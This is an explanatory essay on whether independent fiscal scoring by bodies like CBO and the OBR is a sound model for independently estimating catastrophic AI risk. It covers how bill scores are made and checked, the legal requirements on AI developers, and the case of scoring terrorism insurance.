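# Where the analogy between fiscal scoring and scoring AI catastrophic risk breaks down

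## What fiscal scoring offices do and what a scorer of AI risk would do

Fiscal scoring means estimating, independently of a policy's sponsors, what the policy will do to government spending, revenue and debt. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does this work for Congress. Several dozen other countries have a fiscal council, a publicly funded, independent body that produces or checks budget forecasts and cost estimates. These bodies exist because a politician who proposes a tax cut or a new benefit has a motive to make it look cheap, and most voters and legislators can't redo the calculations.

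Companies that develop advanced AI are in a somewhat similar position. They assess whether their own models could contribute to a disaster, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, and they earn money from the models they judge safe enough to release. So one might want an outside body to make its own estimate of those risks, as CBO does for the cost of a bill. How closely that body could resemble a fiscal council depends on what makes fiscal scoring work, which is easiest to see by following a single bill.

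### A bill and its score

Suppose federal law already obliges the government to refund half of what small towns spend on cleaning up chemical spills. A member of the House of Representatives thinks half is stingy and drafts a bill to raise the refund to 80 percent. (The bill and its numbers are invented.)

The member wants to know what the bill would cost before circulating the draft. CBO works mainly for congressional committees, but according to CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, individual members can also send in draft language, and analysts who have time will give preliminary feedback, usually by phone or email. If the cost looks too high, the member can still cut the refund to 70 percent and avoid an argument later. Suppose the member leaves it at 80 percent, introduces the bill and persuades a committee to approve it. CBO must then produce a cost estimate, because the law requires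 one for every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves, except appropriation bills.

The analysts first estimate what the program will cost if the bill fails. They learn from the agency that runs the program that towns file about 200 claims a year and that the average cleanup costs $250,000. The government refunds half of that, so under current law the program costs $25 million a year, or $250 million over the ten years that a cost estimate covers.

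Next the analysts estimate what the government would spend if the bill passes. An 80 percent refund comes to $200,000 per claim, so 200 claims would cost $40 million a year. But a more generous refund will probably attract towns that currently don't bother with the paperwork. Based on how people responded to similar programs, the analysts estimate 220 claims a year, which raises spending to $44 million a year, or $440 million over the decade. The government would have spent $250 million anyway, so the bill's score is $190 million.

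CBO publishes a specific amount rather than a range, and aims for the middle of the distribution of likely outcomes (CBO 2025). The inputs to that estimate can be uncertain. For example, the Railway Safety Act of 2023 would have set up a fund for responding to hazardous spills, so CBO had to predict how many there would be. It estimated about 80 a year at an average of $230,000 each, using information from the Department of Transportation. CBO can get such information because the Congressional Budget Act authorizes it to obtain data from federal agencies.

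Once the score is published, legislators use it to enforce their own budget rules, so an expensive bill can face procedural obstacles. Anyone else can read it too. If the sponsor has told colleagues that the spill bill costs almost nothing, those colleagues now have an estimate of $190 million from an office with no stake in the bill.

### Baseline projections and cost estimates

The $250 million in this story comes from the baseline projection, which forecasts the whole budget assuming current law doesn't change. The $190 million is the cost estimate, or score, which estimates how much a single bill would change the budget relative to that baseline. People often confuse the two, but they are checked against actual outcomes in different ways.

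A baseline deficit projection can be compared with the actual deficit, which the Treasury reports at the end of the fiscal year. In February 2026 CBO projected a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion, or 5.8 percent of gross domestic product, for the fiscal year that ended on September 30. The projection included laws that had passed both chambers of Congress by January 14 but nothing Congress did afterward, so part of any error may come from new laws rather than bad forecasting.

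A cost estimate is harder to check. Suppose the spill bill becomes law, and ten years later the program has spent $520 million where the analysts expected $440 million. There may have been 18 percent more spills than expected. In that case, the program would have cost about $295 million even without the bill, and the bill added about $225 million. Or the number of spills may have matched the forecast, but the higher refund attracted far more towns than expected, in which case the bill added $270 million. The accounts show $520 million either way, and nobody can observe what the program would have spent over those ten years without the bill. An analyst with good records of spills could more or less tell which explanation is right, but only by making a second estimate. CBO's 2025 primer makes the same point when it describes an estimate for legislation as the difference between "two uncertain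 elements."

### The offices themselves

Congress created CBO through the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 to give itself more power over the budget. The office is nonpartisan, and its economists and budget analysts produce the baseline, cost estimates and much informal advice to committees. For changes to the tax code, it must use figures from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate congressional body. CBO cannot veto a bill, so Congress can pass one despite a very large score.

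The United Kingdom set up its Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010, after years of chancellors issuing their own forecasts. The OBR is closer to the government than CBO is. It produces the official economic and fiscal forecast, normally twice a year, and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal targets. Officials at the Treasury and the tax authority usually draft the policy costings. The OBR challenges them, then states publicly whether it endorses the result as reasonable and central.

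Fiscal councils elsewhere vary in age, size and role. The Dutch planning bureau dates from 1945 and estimates the cost of election platforms for parties that ask it to. Many European councils are much smaller, date from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and mostly review the finance ministry's forecasts. They are all independent, by law or custom, of the government whose numbers they examine, and they routinely publish their work.

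### What a scorer of AI risk would estimate

A catastrophic risk estimate is a stated probability, range or expected loss for a defined AI-caused disaster over a defined period. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how one might produce such an estimate by mapping the causal paths from a hazard to harm, then quantifying how likely and how severe each path is.

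In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that is good at hacking. The risk being scored is a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage within a year of the release. The developer estimates that 50 criminal groups might attempt such an attack, that one in ten would get the model to help despite its safeguards, and that this help would raise each of those five groups' chance of success by 0.02 percentage points. Together, that adds 0.1 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,000. This is the model's marginal risk, which corresponds to a bill's score. It is measured against a baseline in which the developer never releases the model.

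A scorer, meaning whichever body issues the independent estimate, would redo the calculation from the same evidence. Its own testers may get past the safeguards more easily, leading it to expect that four groups in ten would succeed, or twenty groups in all. It may also think the model gives each group more help, say 0.05 percentage points. Twenty groups at 0.05 points each makes one percentage point, ten times the developer's figure. The scorer would then publish its number next to the developer's, with the two assumptions that explain the gap, so that even a legislator who knows nothing about hacking could see what the disagreement is about.

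Jackson and colleagues report that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios and no consensus among specialists on the state of the art. They trace existing attempts to quantify the risk to five research traditions, including nuclear safety engineering and the quantification of cybersecurity risk. Budget scoring is not one of the five, which suggests that the people building these methods have mostly used engineering as a model rather than the work of budget offices.

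### What the law requires of developers in late 2026

No law or code in force in California or the European Union requires a developer to publish a numerical probability of catastrophe, and the main bill before the US Congress would not require it either.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power, and those with large revenues have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify and manage catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send a state office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes a bargain in which the state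 trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. A company can meet all of these duties in prose. The framework must include thresholds, but they are for a model's capabilities, and the company chooses them.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a number. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to modeling systemic risks and estimating the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the result as a probability distribution, a risk matrix, or a verbal grade such as "moderate." Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for state-of-the-art methods without defining them, and they find SB 53 similarly vague about method.

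The main proposal in Washington is the FRONTIER Act. It is narrower than the Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as ranging from AI literacy to international standards. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework and an annual compliance audit. About every three months, they would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A developer would have to publish its risk assessments and their results with every new model. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed private reviewers.

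Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), reviewers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering "the probability and magnitude" of both. This is the language of expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Anyone applying this standard needs some view of how probable a catastrophe is, but the bill's reporting duties don't require anyone to write that probability down. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the whole bill doesn't mention a numerical estimate either. The bill does contain figures for computing power, revenue, penalties and the size of a disaster that counts as catastrophic.

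It is also still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on July 23, 2026 and referred that day to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late August one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. In November, Singer and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with questions that California had begun to answer.

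If a committee approved the FRONTIER Act, CBO would have to score it. The score would cover the cost of a new office in the Commerce Department, developers' registration fees, and perhaps some penalty revenue. It would leave out the bill's effect on the chance of a catastrophe, even though the bill's purpose is to reduce that chance.

A scorer of AI risk may not need developers to supply a number, just as CBO doesn't need one from the sponsor of the spill bill. Many sponsors never offer one. But CBO does need the bill's text to specify who gets a refund, how much, and from what date. A developer's statement that a model poses "low" risk has no such terms, so a scorer would first have to decide which disaster, period and comparison the word refers to.

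### The argument from analogy

The case for treating a fiscal council as the model for an AI risk scorer can be set out in four steps.

1. Independent scoring disciplines the claims that politicians make about budgets.
2. It does so because outcomes test the estimates, because everyone counts by common rules, and because the scorer can obtain the evidence it needs.
3. Independent scoring of AI risk would share those properties.
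4. So independent scoring of AI risk would discipline the claims that developers make about catastrophe.

Step 1 is a fairly safe claim if "discipline" means only that legislators can't easily pass an expensive bill and say it was free once its cost has been published. They do still pass such bills.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is ambiguous. It could mean that fiscal scoring needs all three properties, in which case the argument fails if AI risk scoring lacks any of them. It could also mean that each property contributes something, so a scorer who is weak on one can rely on the others. AI risk scoring might then do some good even if it lacked one.

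AI risk differs from budgets in many ways, but a list of differences proves nothing by itself. Philosophers of science have studied which differences matter to an analogy. Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), distinguished the similarities between two cases from the causal connections within each. For an analogy to hold, the cases must resemble each other, and the features that produce the result in the familiar case must not be known to be absent from the new one. Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), developed this into something closer to a procedure. The person making the argument must state the connection that holds in the familiar case, then check for a "critical difference", which is a known difference in a factor that plays a part in that connection.

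For example, suppose a drug works in mice, and a researcher argues that it will work in people. Mice have tails and people don't, but this difference is harmless because nobody thinks the tail has anything to do with how the drug works. If the drug only becomes active after a certain liver enzyme breaks it down, and people lack that enzyme, the difference seriously weakens the argument, because the drug's effect in mice depended on the enzyme.

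A difference between fiscal scoring and AI risk scoring defeats the analogy only if fiscal scoring depends on the property that AI risk scoring lacks. CBO counts dollars while a risk scorer might count deaths, but that difference seems not to matter. The absence of any outcome to test an estimate against looks more serious, but a critic of the analogy has to show both that AI risk scoring really lacks such outcomes and that fiscal scoring really depends on them. Critics could easily take the second point for granted, since budget offices like to attribute their standing to their accuracy. Their standing might owe more to the law that makes them publish a number before the vote.

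Budget offices sometimes have to estimate the cost of events so rare that there is hardly any record to check the estimate against. How legislators treat these scores could show how much testing against outcomes matters. If they respect them as much as the score of an ordinary spending bill, then such testing can't be the only thing that gives fiscal scoring its force, and its absence would do less damage to the case for scoring AI risk.

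## How often budget estimates can be checked against what happened

The argument from analogy assumes that a fiscal scorer's estimates can eventually be checked against what happened, which gives the scorer a public track record. CBO and the OBR have such a record for their forecasts of the whole budget, which can be checked every year, but their record for individual bills is incomplete. An AI scorer's estimate of marginal risk corresponds to a bill's score, so the record for bills is the fairer comparison.

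### Yearly tests of the baseline

Every winter CBO compares the past fiscal year's budget with its projections. In its latest review, CBO (2026) mainly tested its June 2024 baseline for fiscal year 2025, published a few months before that year began. It chose that baseline because its analysts had used it to score bills affecting 2025.

The baseline leaves out laws passed later, so analysts adjust it before comparing it with the actual budget. They add the estimated effects of every later law, using the scores published when Congress was considering those laws. Any errors in those scores become part of the measured error.

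After this adjustment, CBO had projected $4.9 trillion in revenue for 2025, and the government collected $5.2 trillion. The projection was $334 billion, or 6 percent, too low, which is typical for CBO. Its average error in projections for the year ahead, whether too high or too low, has been about 6 percent for revenue, 3 percent for outlays (spending), and 1.1 percent of GDP for the deficit.

More than a third of the 2025 revenue error came from tariffs. CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties, and the government collected $195 billion because the administration began raising tariff rates in February 2025. CBO doesn't try to predict such decisions. Under an agreement with the budget committees, it ignores a change in administrative policy until the administration has taken official, public action that spells out the details. Yet its reviews have always counted the consequences as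 projection errors, because they can be hard to separate from everything else. This time CBO published the errors in the June 2024 projection both ways:

| Fiscal year 2025 | Customs duties included | Customs duties left out | Average error in past years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $334 billion too low (6%) | $216 billion too low (4%) | 6% |
| Outlays | $121 billion too low (2%) | $121 billion too low (2%) | 3% |
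| Deficit | $214 billion too high (0.7% of GDP) | $95 billion too high (0.3% of GDP) | 1.1% of GDP |

CBO also updated its projection in January 2025. The 2025 deficit was $101 billion smaller than that projection with customs duties included, but $13 billion larger without them. Whether CBO overestimated the deficit therefore depends on whether one holds it responsible for not anticipating the tariffs.

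Court rulings cause the same problem. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections* (2024), testimony to a House committee, CBO's director Phillip Swagel described a test that left out the effects of the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on student loans. The Court has since ruled against many of the new tariffs. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington budget watchdog, points out in its *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* that CBO's February 2026 baseline came before that ruling and still includes the tariff revenue. The tests still have value, because customs duties have their own line in the accounts and anyone who thinks the comparison unfair can subtract them.

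A more serious limit is that these reviews mostly test projections for the year ahead, while a bill's score covers ten years. In an older study of its spending projections, CBO found an average error of 2.3 percent for the coming year and 5.9 percent for the sixth year. One reason was that growth in Medicare and Medicaid spending slowed twice, and both times CBO took several years to fully account for the slowdown in its projections.

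The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must by law assess its own accuracy at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines a March 2024 forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the financial year about to begin. The government borrowed £152 billion. Revenue was close to the forecast, but spending was £64 billion higher. The OBR attributes £26 billion of that to policies announced after the forecast and £18 billion to inflation and interest rates. Most of the rest, about £19 billion, is a remainder that includes faults in the OBR's own models and judgment. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that the policy changes include £10 billion of spending pressures that the Treasury knew about in March 2024 and hadn't mentioned to the OBR.

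These reviews have changed how the OBR forecasts. When energy prices jumped in 2022, the OBR assumed that knock-on effects, such as higher wage demands, would add a quarter to the direct effect on inflation. A year later it concluded that the figure was closer to a half. It has since changed the assumption and updated its equations for wages and some prices. After overestimating alcohol and tobacco duties, it lowered its forecast of how much people would drink and smoke. It is now reviewing its forecast for the tax on insurance premiums, which has usually been too low.

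They also show that a forecast can be close only because its errors mostly cancel out. In July 2020, early in the pandemic, the OBR published a central scenario for the next five years. Borrowing in 2024-25 was close to the scenario, but spending was £216 billion higher and receipts £180 billion higher, largely because of inflation that the OBR hadn't foreseen. The OBR could discover this because borrowing is the difference between spending and receipts, and it can observe both. A bill's score can't be checked this way, because only one of its two amounts is ever observed.

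### Why most scores never face a test

Elmendorf (2013), then CBO's director, told a member of Congress in *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* that the office routinely reviews its past estimates of legislation. But he said it is often "difficult or impossible" to work out what a particular law did to the budget, even in retrospect.

He gave several reasons. Most bills that CBO scores never become law, so there is no outcome to compare with the estimate. Congress amends some of the others after CBO has scored them, and enacts a version CBO never scored. Even when a bill passes unchanged, it usually modifies an existing program, and its effect may be a small part of a very large account. As with the spill bill, there may also be no way to know what would have happened without the law.

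The invented spill bill would cost $19 million a year, and CBO's error in projecting 2025 revenue was more than 17,000 times that amount. Comparing projected and actual federal totals therefore wouldn't reveal an error in the bill's estimate, even if the analysts were off by a factor of ten.

Congress can also change a law before the ten years are up. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, an advocacy group, wants CBO to do more checking of its estimates. The foundation's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO's Estimates* lists the electric vehicle tax credits in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act among CBO's worst misses. CBO first estimated that the credits would cost about $14 billion over a decade. Later estimates ranged from about $200 billion to $400 billion, partly because of a Treasury Department loophole for leased vehicles. The original figure was almost certainly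 far too low, but the later figures are estimates too. Congress repealed the credits in 2025, so nobody will observe what they would have cost over ten years.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the law that repealed it, also has competing estimates. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) estimated that the act would add $1.8 trillion to deficits through 2034, while CBO estimated $4.2 trillion. Both figures include the law's effects on the economy. CRFB is tracking the CEA's projections against actual results, but warns that the results won't necessarily show whether anyone was right about a specific law. Other laws, court rulings and the economy will also have affected the deficit by 2034.

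Actual growth can still give some evidence about an estimate. The CEA expected economic growth to cover more than half of the law's cost and projected growth of roughly 4 percent a year from 2025 through 2028. Growth was about 2.2 percent in fiscal year 2025 and 2.0 percent, at an annual rate, in the first quarter of 2026. That counts against the $1.8 trillion figure, although its defenders can say that growth would have been lower still without the law.

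The OBR ran into the same problem with the UK government's budget of October 2024, which raised spending sharply. It forecast 2 percent growth for 2025, and the latest figure is 1.4 percent. It can't be certain whether it misjudged the economy or the effect of the budget. It thinks it is unlikely to have underestimated the initial boost from the extra spending, as some critics had argued it did, because growth was lower than forecast.

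### The scores that can be checked

The costs of some laws are easier to check. Medicare had no general prescription drug benefit before Congress created Part D in 2003, so the new program's costs appear separately in the accounts. Elmendorf could therefore compare them directly with the score. CBO had projected a net cost of $552 billion through 2013. Ten years later it put the cost at $358 billion, about 35 percent less. The main reason was that drug spending grew more slowly than CBO had assumed, probably because patents on many brand-name drugs expired and few new drugs replaced them. Enrollment was also lower than CBO had expected.

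CBO's estimate for the Recovery Act, the 2009 stimulus law, was closer. CBO estimated $519 billion in outlays through fiscal year 2012, 6.5 percent below the actual $555 billion. The weak economy pushed up spending on unemployment benefits, food assistance and refundable tax credits. Transportation spending, which depended less on the economy, came within about 1 percent of the estimate.

Estimates of what the government will raise by auctioning radio spectrum to wireless companies are also easy to check, because the government can count the payments. CBO expected auctions under a 1997 law to raise about $25 billion, and they raised about a third less. It also expected about $25 billion from auctions under a 2005 law, and they raised about 30 percent more.

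These are a handful of cases out of the hundreds of estimates CBO produces every year, and they aren't a random sample. An estimate is easy to check when the law creates a new program or a separate stream of money. These cases don't tell us much about the accuracy of estimates for laws that adjust an existing program, as most laws do.

Britain has a larger set of checked estimates, though for an unusual kind of policy. Johal and Sousa (2016), in *Anti-avoidance costings*, examined 59 measures against tax avoidance, fraud and unpaid debts for the OBR. Most raised within £50 million a year of the original costing, but a few were far off. A deal to tax money that British residents held in Swiss banks included a one-off levy that the government expected to raise £3.2 billion, but the levy raised £875 million. There was probably less taxable money in Switzerland than the costing assumed, and the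 owners probably moved more of it elsewhere. The government expected new charges on expensive homes held through companies to raise £270 million over four years, but Johal and Sousa put the yield at around £900 million.

Even these checks are weaker than a comparison with the accounts. Johal and Sousa could seldom estimate what would have happened without a measure, because the government kept introducing new ones that overlapped with it. They relied instead on revenue data where available, on rerunning the original calculation with newer inputs, and on what tax authority officials had observed. The tax authority had also drafted the costings, so it was partly assessing its own estimates.

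The OBR had evaluated more than 80 such measures by the time of a later paper. About the same number had raised more than expected as less, but the measures expected to raise the most had fallen short more often than they had exceeded expectations. The OBR looked for a mistake common to the large shortfalls but found a different explanation for each, so it had no simple correction to apply to the next costing.

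The OBR doesn't check most policy costings against what happened. By 2016 there were almost 700 past measures, too many to revisit routinely. Once a policy is in force, its effects show up in the revenue and spending data used for the next forecast. This gradually corrects the forecast, so there is little practical need to ask whether the original costing was right. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, gives an update on only selected earlier measures.

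### A bill that would require follow-up reviews

Some members of Congress want to make CBO check more of its scores. The *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (H.R. 2666, 2025) would require CBO to publish a yearly analysis of every major law for ten years after its enactment, comparing the results with its earlier estimates. A law would count as major if it changed mandatory spending or revenue by at least 0.25 percent of GDP, or roughly $80 billion today. CBO would have to explain to Congress any discrepancy of 10 percent or more between a provision's figure and the earlier estimate. Federal agencies would have to give CBO the information it reasonably requested.

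Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the CBO Scoring Accountability Act in April 2025. PolicySoup, a site that tracks legislation, still lists it as pending in the House Budget Committee.

The bill's wording obscures the main difficulty, which is that a law's actual cost may itself have to be estimated. The bill first requires "an estimate of the costs" that result from a law, and a few lines later it calls the same figure the "actual costs." For Part D the two would be nearly the same. For a law that changed an existing program, the "actual" cost would be a second estimate. If the analysts made the same assumption about people's behavior both times, it could match the original score even though both were wrong. NTUF, which supports the bill, concedes that the reviews may be challenging because so many variables affect both the estimates and the outcomes.

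CBO's January review already includes the kind of comparison the bill asks for. The savings the administration recorded from the 2025 law's changes to the federal student loan program were $23 billion smaller than CBO had estimated. But federal accounts record the expected cost of a loan over its whole life, so the recorded savings also depend on a forecast of how borrowers will repay. The $23 billion is therefore a difference between two forecasts, and it will take years of repayments to show which was closer.

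The 10 percent threshold is also tight. CBO's errors on Part D and both spectrum laws would have far exceeded it, and the explanations would have been about drug patents and the wireless market. Those explanations would satisfy the bill but do little to help Congress judge the next score.

The reviews would be more useful if they covered the parts of each total as well as the total itself. When Congress expanded Medicaid in 2010, CBO assumed that every state would take part and projected 16 million new enrollees by 2019. According to NTUF, enrollment had reached 15 million by that year, although only about three-fifths of the states had joined. Far more people signed up in those states than CBO had expected. The totals nearly match, so comparing them alone would miss this error, which matters for scoring another expansion.

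### What a good baseline record says about unchecked scores

CBO's defenders can reply that it doesn't need to check every score. Its scores depend on the baseline, which is tested every year. If the same office, using the same models and economic forecast, keeps getting the baseline about right, its scores should deserve some trust too.

CBO's record of baseline projections can support some parts of a score and not others. Of the $190 million for the spill bill, $150 million over ten years is for raising the refund on the 200 claims a year that towns would file anyway. The other $40 million is for the 20 extra claims a year that a more generous refund would attract. CBO's past projections for this program are good evidence for the $150 million, about four-fifths of the score, because that amount depends on how many spills there are and what they cost to clean up. The analysts forecast both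 for the baseline, and the yearly comparisons with actual results would have shown if they were bad at it. Those comparisons don't test the estimate of 20 extra claims, which depends on how towns respond to a refund that no town has yet received.

The OBR can forecast total receipts rather well. Its March 2023 forecast for 2024-25 was about 3 percent too low. But this record lends much less support to the estimate for the Swiss tax deal, because nearly all of that estimate depended on how much money people had hidden and what they would do when the government tried to tax it. An office could forecast total receipts this accurately every year without knowing how much untaxed money is held in Swiss accounts.

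The inference is therefore sound when a bill changes the terms of an existing program without changing people's behavior much, or when analysts have seen how people responded to similar changes. It is weak when most of the cost depends on a response that nobody has observed. In that case, scores that have been checked against outcomes are better evidence than the baseline, provided they involved similar uncertainties. The OBR's 80-odd evaluations are useful for judging the costing of a new anti-avoidance measure, but they wouldn't help much with a costing for childcare.

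The yearly reviews do offer some evidence about scores as a group. CBO adds the scores of new laws to its old projections before testing them, so if it regularly underestimated the cost of bills, actual deficits would tend to exceed the adjusted projections. Instead, CBO has overestimated the deficit about two-thirds of the time. This makes a very large bias of that kind less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, which errors elsewhere in the budget may have offset. The test also covers only the first year or so of each new law.

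The OBR has begun to add up the expected yield of recent measures against tax evasion and avoidance and work out what the total implies for the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid. *Estimating the yield from tax compliance policies* reports that measures announced since March 2023 should together reduce the gap by 0.4 percentage points by 2029-30. But the gap has been flat since 2017-18, and the OBR says the expected fall now looks harder to achieve. The comparison can't identify which costing is too optimistic, but it gives a reason to doubt the costings as a group before any shortfall shows up in tax receipts.

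Legislators sometimes fight over how to set the baseline, but a sponsor whose bill is about to get a vote has a more immediate reason to pressure the scorer. An office could resist pressure on its baseline and still give way on a particular bill, so a good record on the baseline is only partial evidence that its scores are honest.

CBO's record of baseline projections is least informative about bills whose cost depends on rare events. CBO can be good at projecting next year's Medicare spending, which changes little from year to year, and still have very little evidence for estimating the cost of insuring buildings against terrorism.

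## Budget estimates for rare catastrophes

CBO has several times had to estimate the cost of a federal program that helps insure buildings against terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, insurance policies for American businesses generally didn't exclude terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $44 billion in 2014 dollars, and many then dropped the coverage or raised its price steeply. Congress feared that developers in high-risk areas would be unable to finance new buildings, so it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the act, insurers must offer businesses terrorism coverage, and the government pays part of the insurers' losses after a large attack.

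This program weakens the distinction between scoring budgets and scoring catastrophes. To estimate its cost, CBO has to put a dollar figure on attacks that depend on the decisions of hostile people and may not happen for decades, if ever.

### How CBO estimated the cost of future attacks

CBO's *S. 2244 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014) is the cost estimate for a Senate bill that would have extended the program for seven years, through 2021. CBO began with the losses insurers could expect from attacks, then worked out the government's share.

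CBO could count past hazardous spills on railways, but the history of terrorist attacks in the United States was too short to rely on, so for terrorism CBO used the models that insurers use to set their prices. These resemble models for hurricanes and earthquakes. An insurer identifies what might be hit, then estimates the damage from events of different severity and how often each will occur. For terrorism, many of these inputs come from experts' opinions about terrorists' activities and capabilities, and from information about failed attacks.

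CBO reviewed the models, talked to the industry's actuaries and arrived at an average insured loss of $2.1 billion a year. About $650 million of that came from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. CBO expected losses to be far below $2.1 billion in most years, with a good chance of no covered attack in any given year. A small chance of enormous losses raises the average.

Under the bill, the government would pay only part of the insured losses from an attack, and nothing unless they exceeded $100 million. Each insurer would first cover a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it had collected the year before on certain types of insurance. The government would then pay 85 percent of losses above the deductible, falling to 80 percent by 2020. Neither the government nor insurers would have to pay for losses beyond $100 billion.

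In a hypothetical example, an attack in 2021 causes $10 billion of insured losses, and the affected insurers' deductibles total $4 billion. The government pays 80 percent of the remaining $6 billion, or $4.8 billion. If the same losses fell on a few small insurers, the deductibles would be lower and the government would pay more, so CBO considered a range of ways that losses might be distributed among insurers. It estimated that federal payments would total $4.0 billion over the program's seven years, or about $570 million a year, which is a little over a quarter of the expected insured losses.

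The government would also recover money after an attack by putting a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, including those of businesses with no terrorism coverage. For all but the largest attacks, the surcharges would have to bring in 135.5 percent of what the government had paid, or $6.5 billion in the invented example. CBO expected them to raise $4.0 billion on average, after subtracting the income and payroll taxes the government would lose as a result. The bill would therefore have no net effect on the deficit over the life of the program.

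CBO wrote that there was "no reliable way to predict" how much insured damage terrorists might cause in a given year, and that actual costs would probably differ a lot from its estimates. It still published specific figures, and explained that they were expected values. The $570 million was roughly what the government would have to charge in premiums each year to cover its expected losses.

The $570 million figure therefore means something different from the score of the spill bill, where analysts expected the government to spend close to their estimate. In any particular year, the government would most likely spend nothing on terrorism claims, but after a very large attack it might spend tens of billions.

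### Twenty-four years without a payment

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program lapsed at the end of 2014, and CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* noted that the government had never paid a claim. Congress revived the program soon afterward and later extended it through 2027. In June 2026, the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* still described federal payments as conditional on the Treasury secretary certifying an attack, so the program has apparently paid no claims in 24 years.

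In 2007 CBO estimated that a seven-year extension would lead to $7.7 billion in federal spending, and the actual amount was zero. That difference alone doesn't show a forecasting error, since CBO had already allowed for a substantial chance of no losses in any given year. CBO's record on these estimates would be terrible if judged by the standards it applies to its baseline.

Suppose the whole $570 million came from one kind of attack, which had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cost the government $57 billion. The chance of 24 years without an attack would be 0.99 to the 24th power, or about 79 percent. If the attack were twice as likely, CBO's estimate would be half of what it should be, but the chance of 24 years without one would still be about 62 percent, so a record like that barely tests the estimate.

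The 24 quiet years would be strong evidence against a $570 million estimate based on smaller, more frequent attacks. If an attack costing the government $2.85 billion had a 1 in 5 chance of happening every year, the probability of 24 years without one would be less than half a percent. The record is therefore good reason to doubt that costly attacks are frequent, but it provides very little evidence about the enormous attacks that led Congress to create the program.

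CBO has changed its estimates for the federal terrorism insurance program even though there have been no payments to compare them with. The 2014 estimate for a seven-year extension was $4.0 billion, about half the 2007 figure. Some of the difference reflects less generous terms for insurers, but CBO had also lowered its estimate of expected losses, and it noted that some commercial modelers had done the same. They may have had good reasons, since experts can learn from foiled plots. But agreement among modelers is weaker evidence than agreement with actual losses, especially since CBO relies on the industry's models and would probably repeat any mistake they share.

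### What Congress did with the score

CBO's methods seem to explain the oddly specific surcharge of 135.5 percent. When businesses pay a surcharge, they have less income left to tax, so CBO subtracts the lost taxes from the revenue the surcharge raises. For 2024 it assumed a loss of 26.2 percent. If the government collects 135.5 percent of what it paid out and loses 26.2 percent of that, it nets almost exactly what it paid out. Whoever drafted the bill apparently worked backward from CBO's assumptions to a surcharge that would make the program score as free.

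The bill's deadline is further evidence of this. The bill required the government to finish collecting by the end of fiscal year 2024, the last year the cost estimate covered. For a later version of the bill, CBO calculated that giving the government ten years after an attack to collect would have added about $1 billion to the ten-year cost but left the cost over all years roughly the same. So legislators had a reason to insist on the earlier date only if they cared about the score.

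This is evidence that an estimate with no track record can still influence a bill. Congress has attached consequences to CBO's published estimates, and those consequences apply whether or not anyone can check the estimates.

But the score mattered less than this suggests, because the net cost it estimated hardly depended on how likely an attack was. Legislators could therefore accept the score without trusting the probabilities behind it. If attacks were ten times as likely as the experts thought, expected payments would be $40 billion instead of $4 billion, but expected surcharges would also be about ten times as large, and the net cost would still be roughly zero.

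They did have to trust that a future government would impose the surcharges. CBO warned that the surcharges were untested and that policymakers might hesitate to tax every commercial policyholder after a very large attack, especially in a weak economy. Two CBO analysts made a similar point about the current program in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (Beider and Torregrosa 2020). The program saves the government money on average, but the government bears the risk of catastrophic losses and could lose money if Congress changed the rules after an attack.

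The $570 million does depend on the probabilities, and Congress has shown little interest in charging insurers a premium based on a figure like that. In January 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services considered H.R. 7128, which would extend the program through 2034. One member proposed an amendment to reduce the government's share of losses and order a study of an annual fee for insurers. It failed 49 to 2, according to the committee's report on the bill, *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). The committee had asked CBO for a cost estimate but hadn't received one when it filed the report in March.

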